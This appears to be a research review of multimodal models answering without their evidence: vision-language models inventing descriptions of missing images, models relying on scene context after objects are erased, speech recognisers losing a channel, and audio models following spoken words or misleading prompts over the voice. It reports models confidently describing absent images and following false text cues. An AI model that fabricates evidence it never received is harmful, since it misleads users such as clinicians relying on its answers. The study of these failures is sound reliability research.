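| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
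| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

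Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy gained by adding them. Every mirage score would then have to be above 0.5, but Gemini 3 Pro's scores on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA are slightly below it. The counts come from a separate part of the study and may reflect different settings. Prompts can affect the results, since merely naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. After subtracting chance accuracy, only five of the nine scores exceed 0.5.

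A high mirage score doesn't mean that a model would hide from a user that an image was missing. The multiple-choice prompts instructed the models to select exactly one answer, so a model that picked the most likely letter was following its instructions. A high score also doesn't mean that the model ignores images when it has them, because the question's wording and the image may both point to the right answer.

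Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about X-rays from the wording alone. They fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every frontier model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The underlying model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training is unlikely to have included the test questions.

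The result shows that ReXVQA's questions and options contain strong clues to their answers, but it is little evidence of skill at reading X-rays. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions beforehand, and a doctor's question about a new patient would not contain the same clues.

### Why accuracy fell when the model was told to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by removing the images and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this guess mode with mirage mode, in which the prompt stays the same and only the image is missing. In guess mode, they told GPT-5.1 that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for its best guess and a reason. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess mode than in mirage mode on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA and MMMU-Pro. It did better in mirage mode on 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects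 and better in guess mode on 5, with 2 ties.

The drop is odd because the question is the same and the added sentence is true. Asadi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 answers more conservatively when it is told the image is missing, and relies on clues it can state openly, such as an implausible option. In mirage mode, it describes an image that would fit the question, and may draw on associations and patterns in the benchmark that it would not otherwise use. For example, describing a typical slide of a disease might produce a feature that only one option mentions.

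The experiment doesn't establish two separate modes of reasoning, because the added sentence changed several things at once. It revealed that the image was missing, called the answer a guess and asked for a written reason. A model might put less reasoning into a guess, or prefer an option that is easy to justify in words. The rest of the prompt also still told the model to answer from the image, which may have affected the result. Adding each part of the sentence alone would help separate these explanations. Another test would be to tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to imagine and describe a likely one before answering. If accuracy recovered, the benefit would come from writing the description, whether or not the model had noticed that the image was missing.

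Asadi and colleagues say their account of the mechanism is inferential, and they ran the comparison only on GPT-5.1. Whatever the mechanism, a benchmark designer who relies on guess mode will keep some questions that the same model could have answered without the image under an ordinary prompt.

### Removing questions that models can answer without the image

B-Clean, the remedy that Asadi and colleagues propose, instead runs each model under comparison on the whole benchmark in mirage mode, without images, and removes any question that at least one model gets right. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, B-Clean removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro.

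On the 240 MicroVQA questions that remained, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, down from 61.5% on the full set. It got 37 right, when random choice would average 48. A model can score below chance here even if the images do no harm, because B-Clean keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image. If the model gets no information from the image and repeats its earlier answer each time, it will score zero.

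Removing the questions that GPT-5.1 got right without images could by itself have cut its accuracy from 61.5% to about 32%, with no change in how it uses images. According to the published counts, the model got 456 of the 1,042 questions right without images and missed 586. With images, it got about 641 right. If those included all 456 of its earlier right answers, the other 185 or so came from the 586 it had missed, an accuracy of about 32%. If they included fewer, its accuracy on the 586 was higher.

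The rest of the fall comes from questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image but a Gemini model got right. B-Clean removed 346 of these, and GPT-5.1 got at least 148 (43%) of them right with the image. Those 148 questions are evidence that the image helped GPT-5.1, but B-Clean discards them because another model got them right without it. In all, B-Clean removed at least four fifths of the questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image and right with it.

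Some of the other models' successes must also be luck. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so B-Clean would discard almost half of a benchmark even if its wording contained no clues. On MicroVQA, if the three models' right answers were unrelated, their success rates would lead B-Clean to remove 79% of questions. It removed 77%, so their successes overlapped hardly more than they would by chance. A fixed set of questions that reveal their answers would have produced more overlap, while weak clues spread over many questions would fit this result. Adding more models can only shrink the cleaned benchmark further.

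On MMMU-Pro, by contrast, the three models scored between 67% and 73% on the remaining questions, all of which they had failed without images. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.2%, compared with 68.0% on the full benchmark. These results are good evidence that the models can use images when the wording is not enough.

Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures and recommend them only for comparing the models involved. Even these comparisons are uncertain. Cleaning changed the ranking on two benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but they finished only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA. Running the models again without images on the surviving questions would provide a baseline accuracy that B-Clean had not forced to zero. The gap between that baseline and the score with images would be a fairer estimate of what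 the images contribute.

### Text clues or a false internal image

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that mirages have two causes. In textual bias, the wording favours an answer and the model gives it without forming anything like an image. In the other, the model builds a "spurious image", an internal representation resembling what a real picture would produce, and answers from that. If this is right, removing giveaway clues from the text would prevent only the mirages caused by textual bias.

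Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for traces of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer. The researchers trained a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict from these numbers whether a response given with the image was really a mirage. Nobody can observe that directly, so they used a substitute. They ran each question with and without its image. If the answers matched and the wording was very similar, they labelled the response with the image mirage-like. If the model admitted that the image was missing when it was removed, they labelled that response non-mirage-like. They dropped unclear cases.

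They also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times, and looked for questions where one phrasing led to a mirage-like response and another didn't. The two phrasings share an image and a meaning, so a probe can't separate them by topic alone.

| Percentage correct, paired questions | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, linear probe on activations with the image | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
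| Ovis, classifier using only the response's words | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen, linear probe on activations with the image | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, classifier using only the response's words | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |

Chance is 50%. The probes clearly beat the word-based classifier on VQA-RAD, but some margins elsewhere are small. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, the paired data contained only 18 examples. A probe on another part of the network scored 63.3% there, below the word-based classifier, although Ben-Levi and colleagues say that their linear probes beat it throughout.

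Probes did much better, at 71% to 97%, when they received the difference between activations with and without the image. These results are less impressive than they sound because the labels depend on what the model wrote without the image, and the difference includes activations from that run. A probe could score well by detecting that the model had admitted the image was missing, without detecting anything about how the model used the image when it had one.

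The labels are also a problem for the other probes. If an X-ray is normal and the model also outputs "normal" without it, the two responses may match even though the model read the X-ray correctly. A model may also request a missing image but ignore it once it is supplied. The probes may therefore measure how strongly a phrasing invites an answer, which would affect whether the model reports that an image is missing but not necessarily whether it uses an image it has.

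The case for two causes rests mainly on differences between the benchmarks. Probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the questions with mirage-like responses needed the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this to mean that VQA-RAD mirages come mostly from spurious images, while the other two benchmarks mix both causes and so blur the signal. They add a measure of how much the wording helps:

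Prior Harnessing Index = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, meaning the question typically made the correct answer about three times as likely as the bare prompt did. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the question made the correct answer less likely. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that the text is too weak to explain the VQA-RAD mirages.

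But the index covers only the correct answer. The wording of a question such as "where is the fracture?" could by itself push a model firmly towards the wrong answer, which would also make the index negative. So a low index doesn't imply a false internal image. Restricting the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA training data to questions that seemed to need the image didn't improve the probes either, though it should have if those questions had mostly one cause.

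Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the split as a hypothesis and say that testing it requires interventions. For example, researchers could alter the activations that a probe identifies and see whether the model stops describing an absent image. If the description changed but the model's preference among the answers didn't, that would suggest the model based its answer on the text and produced an image description to fit. If both changed, that would strengthen the case that the answer depended on a spurious image.

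### Detecting a missing image or training the model to notice

Ordinary software can check whether a request contains an image, but catching a blank or mismatched one requires checking its content. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with text, to measure how well the image fits the question at successive layers, and withholds the answer if the fit is poor. Across 14 vision-language models, between 57.3% and 75.0% of answers were mirages before filtering. The detector alone reduced that to 7.5%, and it sorted images into related, unrelated, and blank or noisy with 83.5% accuracy.

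Filtering also discards correct answers. Ahmed and colleagues compared detectors of this kind with their own method, which trains a model to decline. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one detector and the training each reduced unsupported answers to 6.0%. On questions with valid images, the unfiltered model was correct 55.2% of the time, the trained model 45.4%, and the filtered model 38.4%. Unlike filtering, which only removes answers, training can also improve the ones that remain.

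Fine-tuning can raise or lower the rate of unsupported answers, depending on the training examples. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned the same model only on questions with their proper images, its rate of unsupported answers to blank and mismatched images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. A hospital that adapted a model to its own scans in this way could make the problem worse without detecting it in ordinary accuracy tests. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the rate at 77.3%. Including blank and mismatched images in the training, with declining as the correct response, lowered it to 6.1%.

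This training carried over to images that were partly degraded. As Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images, the rate at which the trained model declined rose from 22.2% to 74.8%, although it had not been trained to decline blurred images.

A system can also compare a model's answers with and without the image before releasing an answer. Asadi and colleagues report that a companion study did this with a group of models that interpret heart images, and also rephrased the questions and checked the models against other kinds of data. The individual models still produced mirages, but the combined system produced none and kept its diagnostic accuracy.

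Comparing a model's answers with and without the images is informative over many cases, because a model that uses its images should give different answers when they are removed. For a single patient, the comparison is ambiguous, because if the scan is normal and "normal" is also the model's default answer, the two answers will match whether or not the model used the scan. Substituting a scan with a known abnormality is a better check, since a model that uses the scan should then stop answering "normal".

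## An object erased from a photograph

A fallback cue can come from the same channel as the evidence it replaces. If someone edits a cup out of a photograph of a breakfast table, the image still shows a saucer, a spoon and a coffee pot, which usually go with a cup. A model asked whether there is a cup can then base its answer on the rest of the scene.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains an object. It found that models tended to report absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. A correct "yes" is harder to interpret than a false one, because a real cup on a breakfast table is both visible and typical of the scene, and the model could have relied on either cue. To separate the two cues, experimenters have to remove the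 object and keep the scene.

### Hiding most of the picture

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) first discarded image tokens, the units in which a vision-language model passes a picture to its language part. Dropping a random 75% of them lowered the POPE accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens removed than with the full set.

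This doesn't show that the models ignore the picture, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between regions by that stage, and the remaining tokens may still describe the missing parts. Blacking out pixels before encoding avoids the problem. When Lan and colleagues blacked out three quarters of each picture, the accuracy of seven models fell from 94–98% to 76–81%. Guessing would score 50%, so the models lost between a third and two fifths of their advantage over chance, though Lan and colleagues consider the loss small for so much damage.

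Most of the new errors were missed objects. With most of the scene gone, Qwen3-VL-8B tended to answer "no". In a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown", its detection rate for objects in the original picture fell from 95% to 58%, while it still correctly answered "no" for 96% of absent objects.

### Hiding only the object

The opposite happened when only the object was removed and the rest of the scene stayed. Lan and colleagues took POPE questions whose right answer was "yes" and either blacked out the object's exact pixels, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or used an image editor to replace it with something unrelated. They also applied both kinds of blackout to MME, a broader benchmark.

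| Percentage of "yes" answers | POPE, original | POPE, masked | POPE, boxed | POPE, swapped | MME, original | MME, masked | MME, boxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 | 83 | 59 | 28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 | 85 | 65 | 41 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 | 80 | 60 | 35 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 | 83 | 64 | 40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 | 79 | 59 | 45 |
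| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 | 74 | 48 | 20 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 94 | 67 | 46 | not tested | 82 | 54 | 27 |

A glove-shaped hole on a baseball player's hand still shows the outline of a glove, so "yes" may be a sensible answer to the masked picture. Hiding the outline with the box lowered the "yes" rate by a further 10 to 31 points, so some of the "yes" answers under the mask must have depended on the outline or on the object's immediate surroundings, which the box also covers. With the box, five of the seven models still answered "yes" more than half the time, but the box could be hiding a glove.

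The swap removes both justifications for answering "yes", because the picture now shows something else where the object was and the right answer is "no". The six models tested still answered "yes" to between 27% and 63% of the questions. On unedited pictures, they wrongly reported absent objects only 1% to 12% of the time, so a general tendency to answer "yes" explains little of this. The swap affected some models more than others. Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of "yes" answers fell from 74% with the box to 35%, so it used the new object as evidence. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate fell only from 71% to 63%.

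Masking the object lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's "yes" rate by 24 points on MME, compared with 6 on POPE, so an outline is not enough to keep the model answering "yes" on every kind of question. But MME also asks about colours and counts, and neither an outline nor a scene shows the colour of a glove. The larger falls on MME could therefore occur whether the model relies on the outline or the scene, and the swap remains the best evidence that the scene itself supports the answer.

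An object can also provide context for its own parts, as a scene does for the objects in it. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) edits real photographs to remove a part that the object's function implies, and finds that models often still report the part as visible.

### The decision margin

A model's answer can stay the same while its support for that answer weakens. Lan and colleagues measured this with the decision margin, calculated from the probabilities of the first word of the answer:

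Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

The margin is the logarithm of the odds, like the preference s between a text's answer and an image's answer. The answer changes only when the margin crosses zero, so a model whose margin starts far above zero can lose a lot of evidence and still give the same answer.

On 149 POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes", the average margin was 4.56 with the original picture, 2.20 with the object masked, 1.14 with it boxed and 1.05 with it swapped. A margin of 4.56 means odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of "yes". Masking cut those odds to about 9 to 1, at which a model still answers "yes".

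The margins also give a rough estimate of how much support for "yes" comes from outside the object. The average margin was −0.14 with an entirely black picture. The original picture raised it by 4.70 and the masked picture by 2.34, so about half of the support remained without the object's pixels, though that half includes any contribution from the object's outline. With the box, about a quarter remained.

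### When models choose "unknown"

Lan and colleagues also let the models answer "unknown" in tests that degraded the whole picture. When the image was 75% random noise and 25% photograph, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" on 81% of questions and Gemma-3-12B on 78%. Molmo-7B-D chose it on 16%, and the other four models chose it on at most 3%.

In the condition that Lan and colleagues call "no image", the models actually received a black picture, because some of them don't accept a question without an image. This is a different test from sending no image at all, which often leads models to describe one confidently. Neither Qwen3-VL-32B nor Gemma-3-12B ever chose "unknown" for the black picture, although it contains less evidence than the noisy one. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "no" to all 300 questions, which is defensible because a black picture shows no glove. Gemma-3-12B's answers are harder to defend,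 since it answered "yes" to 36% of the questions, whether or not the original had contained the object.

These two models seem to abstain based more on whether the picture looks damaged than on how much evidence is missing. If so, an "unknown" option may help little when someone has erased an object cleanly, because the edited photograph looks normal. Lan and colleagues didn't offer that option in their masking and swapping tests.

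### Measuring reliance on the scene and on written words

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, avoid the black silhouette by inpainting, in which software fills the hole with plausible background. They erased every labelled instance of an object from each of 100 photographs, left the objects that usually accompany it, and asked whether the erased object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. A model's reliance on the scene is the difference:

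reliance = P(wrong answer | misleading case) − P(wrong answer | control)

Suppose a mouse has been erased from beside a keyboard in a photograph. If a model gives "yes" a 40% probability when asked whether the picture contains a mouse, and 5% when asked about a giraffe, its reliance is the difference, 0.35. The subtraction removes any general tendency to answer "yes" and any effect of the editing that applies equally to both questions. The average reliance across 30 models was 0.27.

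The same formula measures reliance on written words. In one version, Mohammad and Younis pasted onto the picture a sentence stating that a visible object was absent. The control sentence stated that the object was present. In another version, they pasted on a label naming an absent object and asked about that object. The control label named an object that was in the picture.

Inpainting can leave traces of the erased object, such as its shadow. An object detector still found the object in 20 of the 100 pictures. Excluding those pictures lowered average reliance to 0.23 but barely changed the ranking of the models. As a placebo test on two models, Mohammad and Younis inpainted patches of background instead. This moved the log-odds of the answer about a tenth as much as erasing the object.

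A model's measured reliance on the scene helped predict its errors on unedited photographs. Across 18 models, reliance had a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings) with how often they reported plausible but absent objects in photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. The correlation was still 0.77 after accounting for each model's tendency to answer "yes". On DASH-B, a set of web images selected because they make models report absent objects, the tendency to answer "yes" predicted errors better than reliance did, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.59 respectively across 30 models.

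For written words, a model's reliance on a cue predicted how it would behave only when the test used the same kind of cue. Models that relied more on pasted labels were also misled more by real handwritten stickers, with a correlation of 0.93 across nine models that Mohammad and Younis had not used to design the method. Reliance on sentences denying an object had a correlation of −0.50 with the effect of the stickers. A model that resists one kind of text in a picture may therefore still follow another.

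Mohammad and Younis then used reliance to choose a model for a new set of images:

predicted error = error on ordinary questions + sum over cues of (reliance × share of new questions on which the cue misleads)

A separate detector estimates that share, so the candidate models don't have to run on the new images. In tests with predictions fixed in advance, 80% of the questions were misleading. On two other image collections, Objects365 and OpenImages, the chosen model's error was 18.8%, against 30.4% for the model with the lowest error on ordinary questions. A simpler rule is to choose the model with the fewest false "yes" answers on POPE's hardest questions. It picked the same model on earlier test sets from these collections but did worse across a wider range of tests.

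The method predicted a gain on new COCO photographs but brought no clear one. It also predicted an average error of 35.2%, while the models' actual error was 7.7%. All 21 candidates had correctly answered about 70% of the misleading questions in an earlier set of COCO photographs. One possible reason is that erasing an object leaves a scene still arranged around it, such as a hand curled around nothing, unlike a scene that never contained the object. The models may also have seen COCO pictures in training, which Mohammad and Younis did not test. Reliance measured by erasing objects is better at ranking models than at predicting how often they will fail.

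### Suppressing one cue can expose another

A developer can try to train a model not to rely too much on the scene. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, warned that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. They built UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which a classifier must tell city cars from country cars. In training, both the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, match the type of car 95% of the time. Testing each cue separately shows whether a fix for one has increased the errors caused by the other.

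They also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a widely used photo collection. Many of its training pictures of cardboard boxes carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered a standard classifier's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cardboard boxes by 40 points. Another classifier had been trained on pictures with altered textures to make it rely less on texture. The watermark raised this classifier's accuracy on cardboard boxes by 52 points, so by that measure the training had increased reliance on the watermark. But its overall accuracy fell by less, 17.3 points compared with 26.7, although from a lower starting point.

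The 2025 paper *MiMu*, which presents a method for suppressing several shortcuts together, still listed how they interact as an open question. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified linear classifier, in which cues add up much as text and image evidence do in the additive rule. Suppose a bird's shape contributes 1.5 towards the right answer, a watermark adds 1 and a misleading background subtracts 2. The total is 0.5, so the classifier is right. If training removes the watermark's influence, the total falls to −0.5 and the classifier is wrong. The background's weight has not changed, but it now decides the answer because the watermark no longer offsets it.

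Alavi tested this on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the watermark's influence lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Removing the background's influence lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Either remedy still improved accuracy on the group of pictures with the lowest accuracy, and using both raised it from 66.5% to 98.2%.

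Applying both remedies requires knowing both shortcuts. In another experiment, Alavi gave a network eight shortcuts for telling cats from dogs and removed the influence of four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the remaining four were misleading.

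## Speech systems that lose the speaker's face or voice

Training a classifier to rely less on one cue can leave it more exposed to another, and the same happens in speech recognition with whole channels, such as sound or video. An audio-visual speech recogniser transcribes speech from both the sound and a video of the speaker's lips. The video helps most in noisy rooms, because background noise doesn't affect how the lips look. But if the speaker turns away or switches off the camera, the recogniser has only the sound.

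Sound carries the full speech signal, whereas many speech sounds look the same on the lips. A network trained on both sound and lip movements therefore tends to underuse the lip movements, an instance of modality competition.

### Hiding a channel during training

In *Recurrent Neural Network Transducer for Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Makino, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained recognisers on 31,000 hours of YouTube clips. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

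| Word error rate | Sound and video | Sound only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate recogniser trained for each kind of input | 20.5% | 21.5% | 48.5% |
| One recogniser trained on both channels | 20.5% | 24.0% | 98.8% |
| The same, with a 30% chance of hiding the sound in training | 19.8% | 46.0% | 50.3% |
| The same, with a further 10% chance of hiding the video | 20.0% | 45.6% | 55.3% |

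The recogniser trained on both audio and video made more errors without video than one trained only on audio. Without sound, it got almost every word wrong, although a dedicated lip-reader got about half of them right from the lips alone.

The usual remedy is modality dropout, which hides a channel at random during training:

1. For each training clip, the training program draws a random number to decide whether to hide a channel.
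2. To hide the video, it replaces the video's features with zeros. It can do this for the whole clip, or draw again for each frame and leave scattered gaps.
3. The recogniser transcribes what remains, and the program compares the result with the full correct transcript.
4. The program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error and moves on to the next clip.

The network receives v_i, the video features of frame i, multiplied by 1 to keep them or 0 to hide them. Hiding whole clips uses one multiplier z for every frame in the clip, giving z × v_i, while hiding single frames uses a separate multiplier z_i for each frame, giving z_i × v_i.

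When the video goes missing during use, the system fills the gap with the same zeros that the network was trained on.

Makino and colleagues mainly hid the sound during training, because the network had made little use of the lips. The error rate on video alone fell from 98.8% to 50.3%, close to that of the dedicated lip-reading model, and the error rate with both channels fell slightly. But the error rate on sound alone almost doubled, and also hiding the video in some clips barely helped. Makino and colleagues concluded that simply concatenating the audio and video features does not handle missing channels well.

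### Missing video should never do harm

Chang, Braga and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, proposed that extra video, in training or in use, should only help. A recogniser trained on sound and video should do best when it has both, and without video it should do at least as well as one trained on sound alone. The 2019 recogniser does not meet this standard, since its error rate without video is 24.0%, against 21.5% for the sound-only recogniser.

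Training with video dropout doesn't guarantee that an audiovisual model will do as well without video as a model trained on sound alone. Chang and colleagues tested an LSTM, an older type of network, on speech with equally loud noise. Trained on sound alone, it had an error rate of 46.4%. Trained on both channels and tested without video, it had an error rate of 51.5%, which video dropout lowered only to 48.1%. Conformers, a newer type of network, could do at least as well as their audio-only versions when trained with dropout. Losing every second video frame harms accuracy much less than losing half the video in one stretch.

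Chang and colleagues therefore proposed a cascade, in which one network processes the sound and a second adds the video to the first one's output. Without video, the system skips the second network. If developers train the sound network first and then freeze it, the cascade without video cannot do worse than the sound network alone. In their tests, training both networks together worked better and still met the standard.

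The standard compares a system only with its own sound-only version, so a recogniser that makes poor use of the video can pass. *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that dropout can produce such a recogniser. The researchers used Mandarin conversations recorded from across a living room, often with people talking over each other. They counted wrong characters rather than wrong words, and removed increasing shares of the video.

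| Character error rate by share of video missing | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sound only | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Trained on both, no dropout | 21.1% | 23.8% | 25.6% | 25.9% | 26.7% |
| Dropout in half the training clips | 21.7% | 22.6% | 23.4% | 24.5% | 25.6% |
| Dropout in every training clip | 23.3% | 23.7% | 24.3% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| Dai and colleagues' final system | 21.1% | 21.8% | 22.8% | 24.0% | 24.9% |

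Complete video of the speaker cut the error rate by 4.0 points compared with sound alone when the recogniser was trained without dropout, but by only 1.9 points when every training clip had gaps. Raising the dropout rate also made the recogniser's transcripts and internal activations more like those of the sound-only recogniser. Dai and colleagues call this dropout-induced modality bias. The recogniser handles missing video better because it has come to rely on the sound even when the video is there.

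The proposed remedy starts with a teacher model, a recogniser trained on complete video. A student model with the same design is trained on video with gaps, and the training penalises differences between its internal activations and the teacher's on the same clip. The student therefore has to fill the gaps using both the remaining frames and the sound, instead of relying on the sound alone. For clips with no video at all, the system skips the video part and switches on adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the part that processes sound.

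The final system matched the recogniser without dropout on complete video. It was also the only system in the table trained on both sound and video to meet Chang and colleagues' standard when all the video was missing, though by only 0.2 points. Dai and colleagues' cascade had an error rate of 28.2% without video, higher than that of their separate sound-only recogniser. They had trained the cascade's two parts together, so the guarantee for a frozen sound network did not apply.

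Some recent systems build the switch to audio into the network. A facial-expression recogniser in *Solution to the 10th ABAW Expression Recognition Challenge* (2026) combines video dropout with a layer that detects when a stretch of video is entirely missing, sets the video's contribution to zero and passes on only the audio features. Such a switch depends on the video being marked as absent, so it would not react to a clear video of the wrong face.

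### How recent recognisers respond to noise

Losing the sound still reduces accuracy far more than losing the video. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, removed one channel at a time from six recent audio-visual speech recognisers. Error rates on clean speech hardly changed without video, but most of the systems made ten to a hundred times as many errors without sound. The four that had never been trained on video alone failed almost completely without sound, while the two that had been trained on lip reading as a separate task did better.

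Cappellazzo and colleagues then measured how much each channel contributed as they added noise. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the log-probability of an output word when that feature joins a random selection of the others. The share for sound is then:

share of sound = sum of absolute Shapley values for sound features ÷ sum for all features

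On clean speech, the audio share was 63% to 73% for most of the recognisers. With background chatter at ten times the power of the speech, it fell to between 38% and 46%. One recogniser, Auto-AVSR, stayed at about 57% regardless of the noise. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it merges the channels with weights that don't change with the quality of the input.

Most of these recognisers therefore shift weight from sound to video when the sound is noisy, as the formula for combining sight and touch prescribes. Cappellazzo and colleagues expected the video to dominate almost completely and consider the remaining reliance on sound too high. Their measure can't show whether it is, because it counts influence towards a wrong word the same as influence towards the right one, and because the ideal share depends on how much usable speech the noise had left. Showing that a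 recogniser relies too much on noisy sound would require reducing the weight of the sound and checking whether errors fall.

### When the words contradict the voice

A transcript leaves out much of what a recording contains, such as the speaker's age, the tone of voice and the traffic outside. Audio language models, which answer questions about recordings, should be able to use all of this information. If someone asks how a speaker feels, the voice is the primary evidence and the words are a possible fallback cue. Although the recording contains both, the model can lose information about the voice during processing, because training on transcription rewards a network for keeping the words and discarding the rest.

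Ordinary test scores are a poor measure of which cues a model uses, because many questions can be answered without the recording. One benchmark question asks for the source of "the moo sound", so its wording gives away the answer. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks with and without the audio. Depending on the benchmark, the models answered 26% to 40% of questions correctly both with and without the audio, and another 22% to 30% correctly only with it. Without the audio, they kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy. Most questions have four options, so models can get some right by guessing, and subtracting chance from both scores lowers that range to roughly 29% to 45%.

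Foo and colleagues also cut each recording into pieces and found that about 96% of the questions that needed audio could be answered from at least one piece. This figure makes the models seem to need less audio than they do, because each piece gives a model another chance to guess. With five pieces and four answer options, random guessing would produce at least one right answer 76% of the time.

A stricter test puts the words and the voice in conflict. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) introduces VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 synthetic clips in which the speaker makes a false statement about the sound of the recording. For example, an elderly voice says "I am a child", or several people say that only one person is speaking. Models answer a multiple-choice question about the sound, with both the true answer and the spoken claim among the options. Twelve models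 scored between 6% and 31%. On average, they chose the true answer 15% of the time and the spoken claim 64% of the time.

Some models did better when there were no words to follow. Pang and colleagues played the clips backwards to seven models. Reversing a clip makes the words unintelligible but keeps features such as pitch and loudness. GPT-4o Audio's score rose from 8.6% to 43.9%, and Audio Flamingo 3's from 17.4% to 38.8%. Degrading the words, which were the fallback cue, improved the answers, and this would not happen if the models could not process the voice at all.

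*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) separated the influence of the spoken words from that of the prompt. Its 2,756 clips cover emotion, background sound, and the speaker's age and gender. In one condition, the spoken words pointed to the wrong answer. In another, the words matched the voice, but a written prompt gave a false description of the recording, such as calling a happy speaker sad. In the hardest condition, both the words and the prompt were misleading. Seven models answered in their own words, and another language model graded the answers.

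| Accuracy across seven models | Words mislead | Prompt misleads | Both mislead | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.4–14.6% | 1.3–25.9% | 0–3.4% | 51.7% |
| Background sound | 0.7–14.3% | 2.4–29.8% | 0–7.9% | 75.0% |
| Speaker's age or gender | 0.9–72.8% | 0–52.2% | 3.4–34.1% | 100% |

The human scores come from a sample of 300 clips. People identified the intended emotion only about half the time, so the synthetic voices must often have expressed it weakly, and some reliance on the words is reasonable. Weak expression doesn't explain the models' results for age and gender, which every listener identified correctly, or emotion scores below the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions.

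GPT-4o-Audio did worst overall and seems to have followed whatever text it received. When the prompt named the correct emotion, the model was right 93.6% of the time. When both the prompt and the words were misleading, it gave the misleading answer 99.7% of the time.

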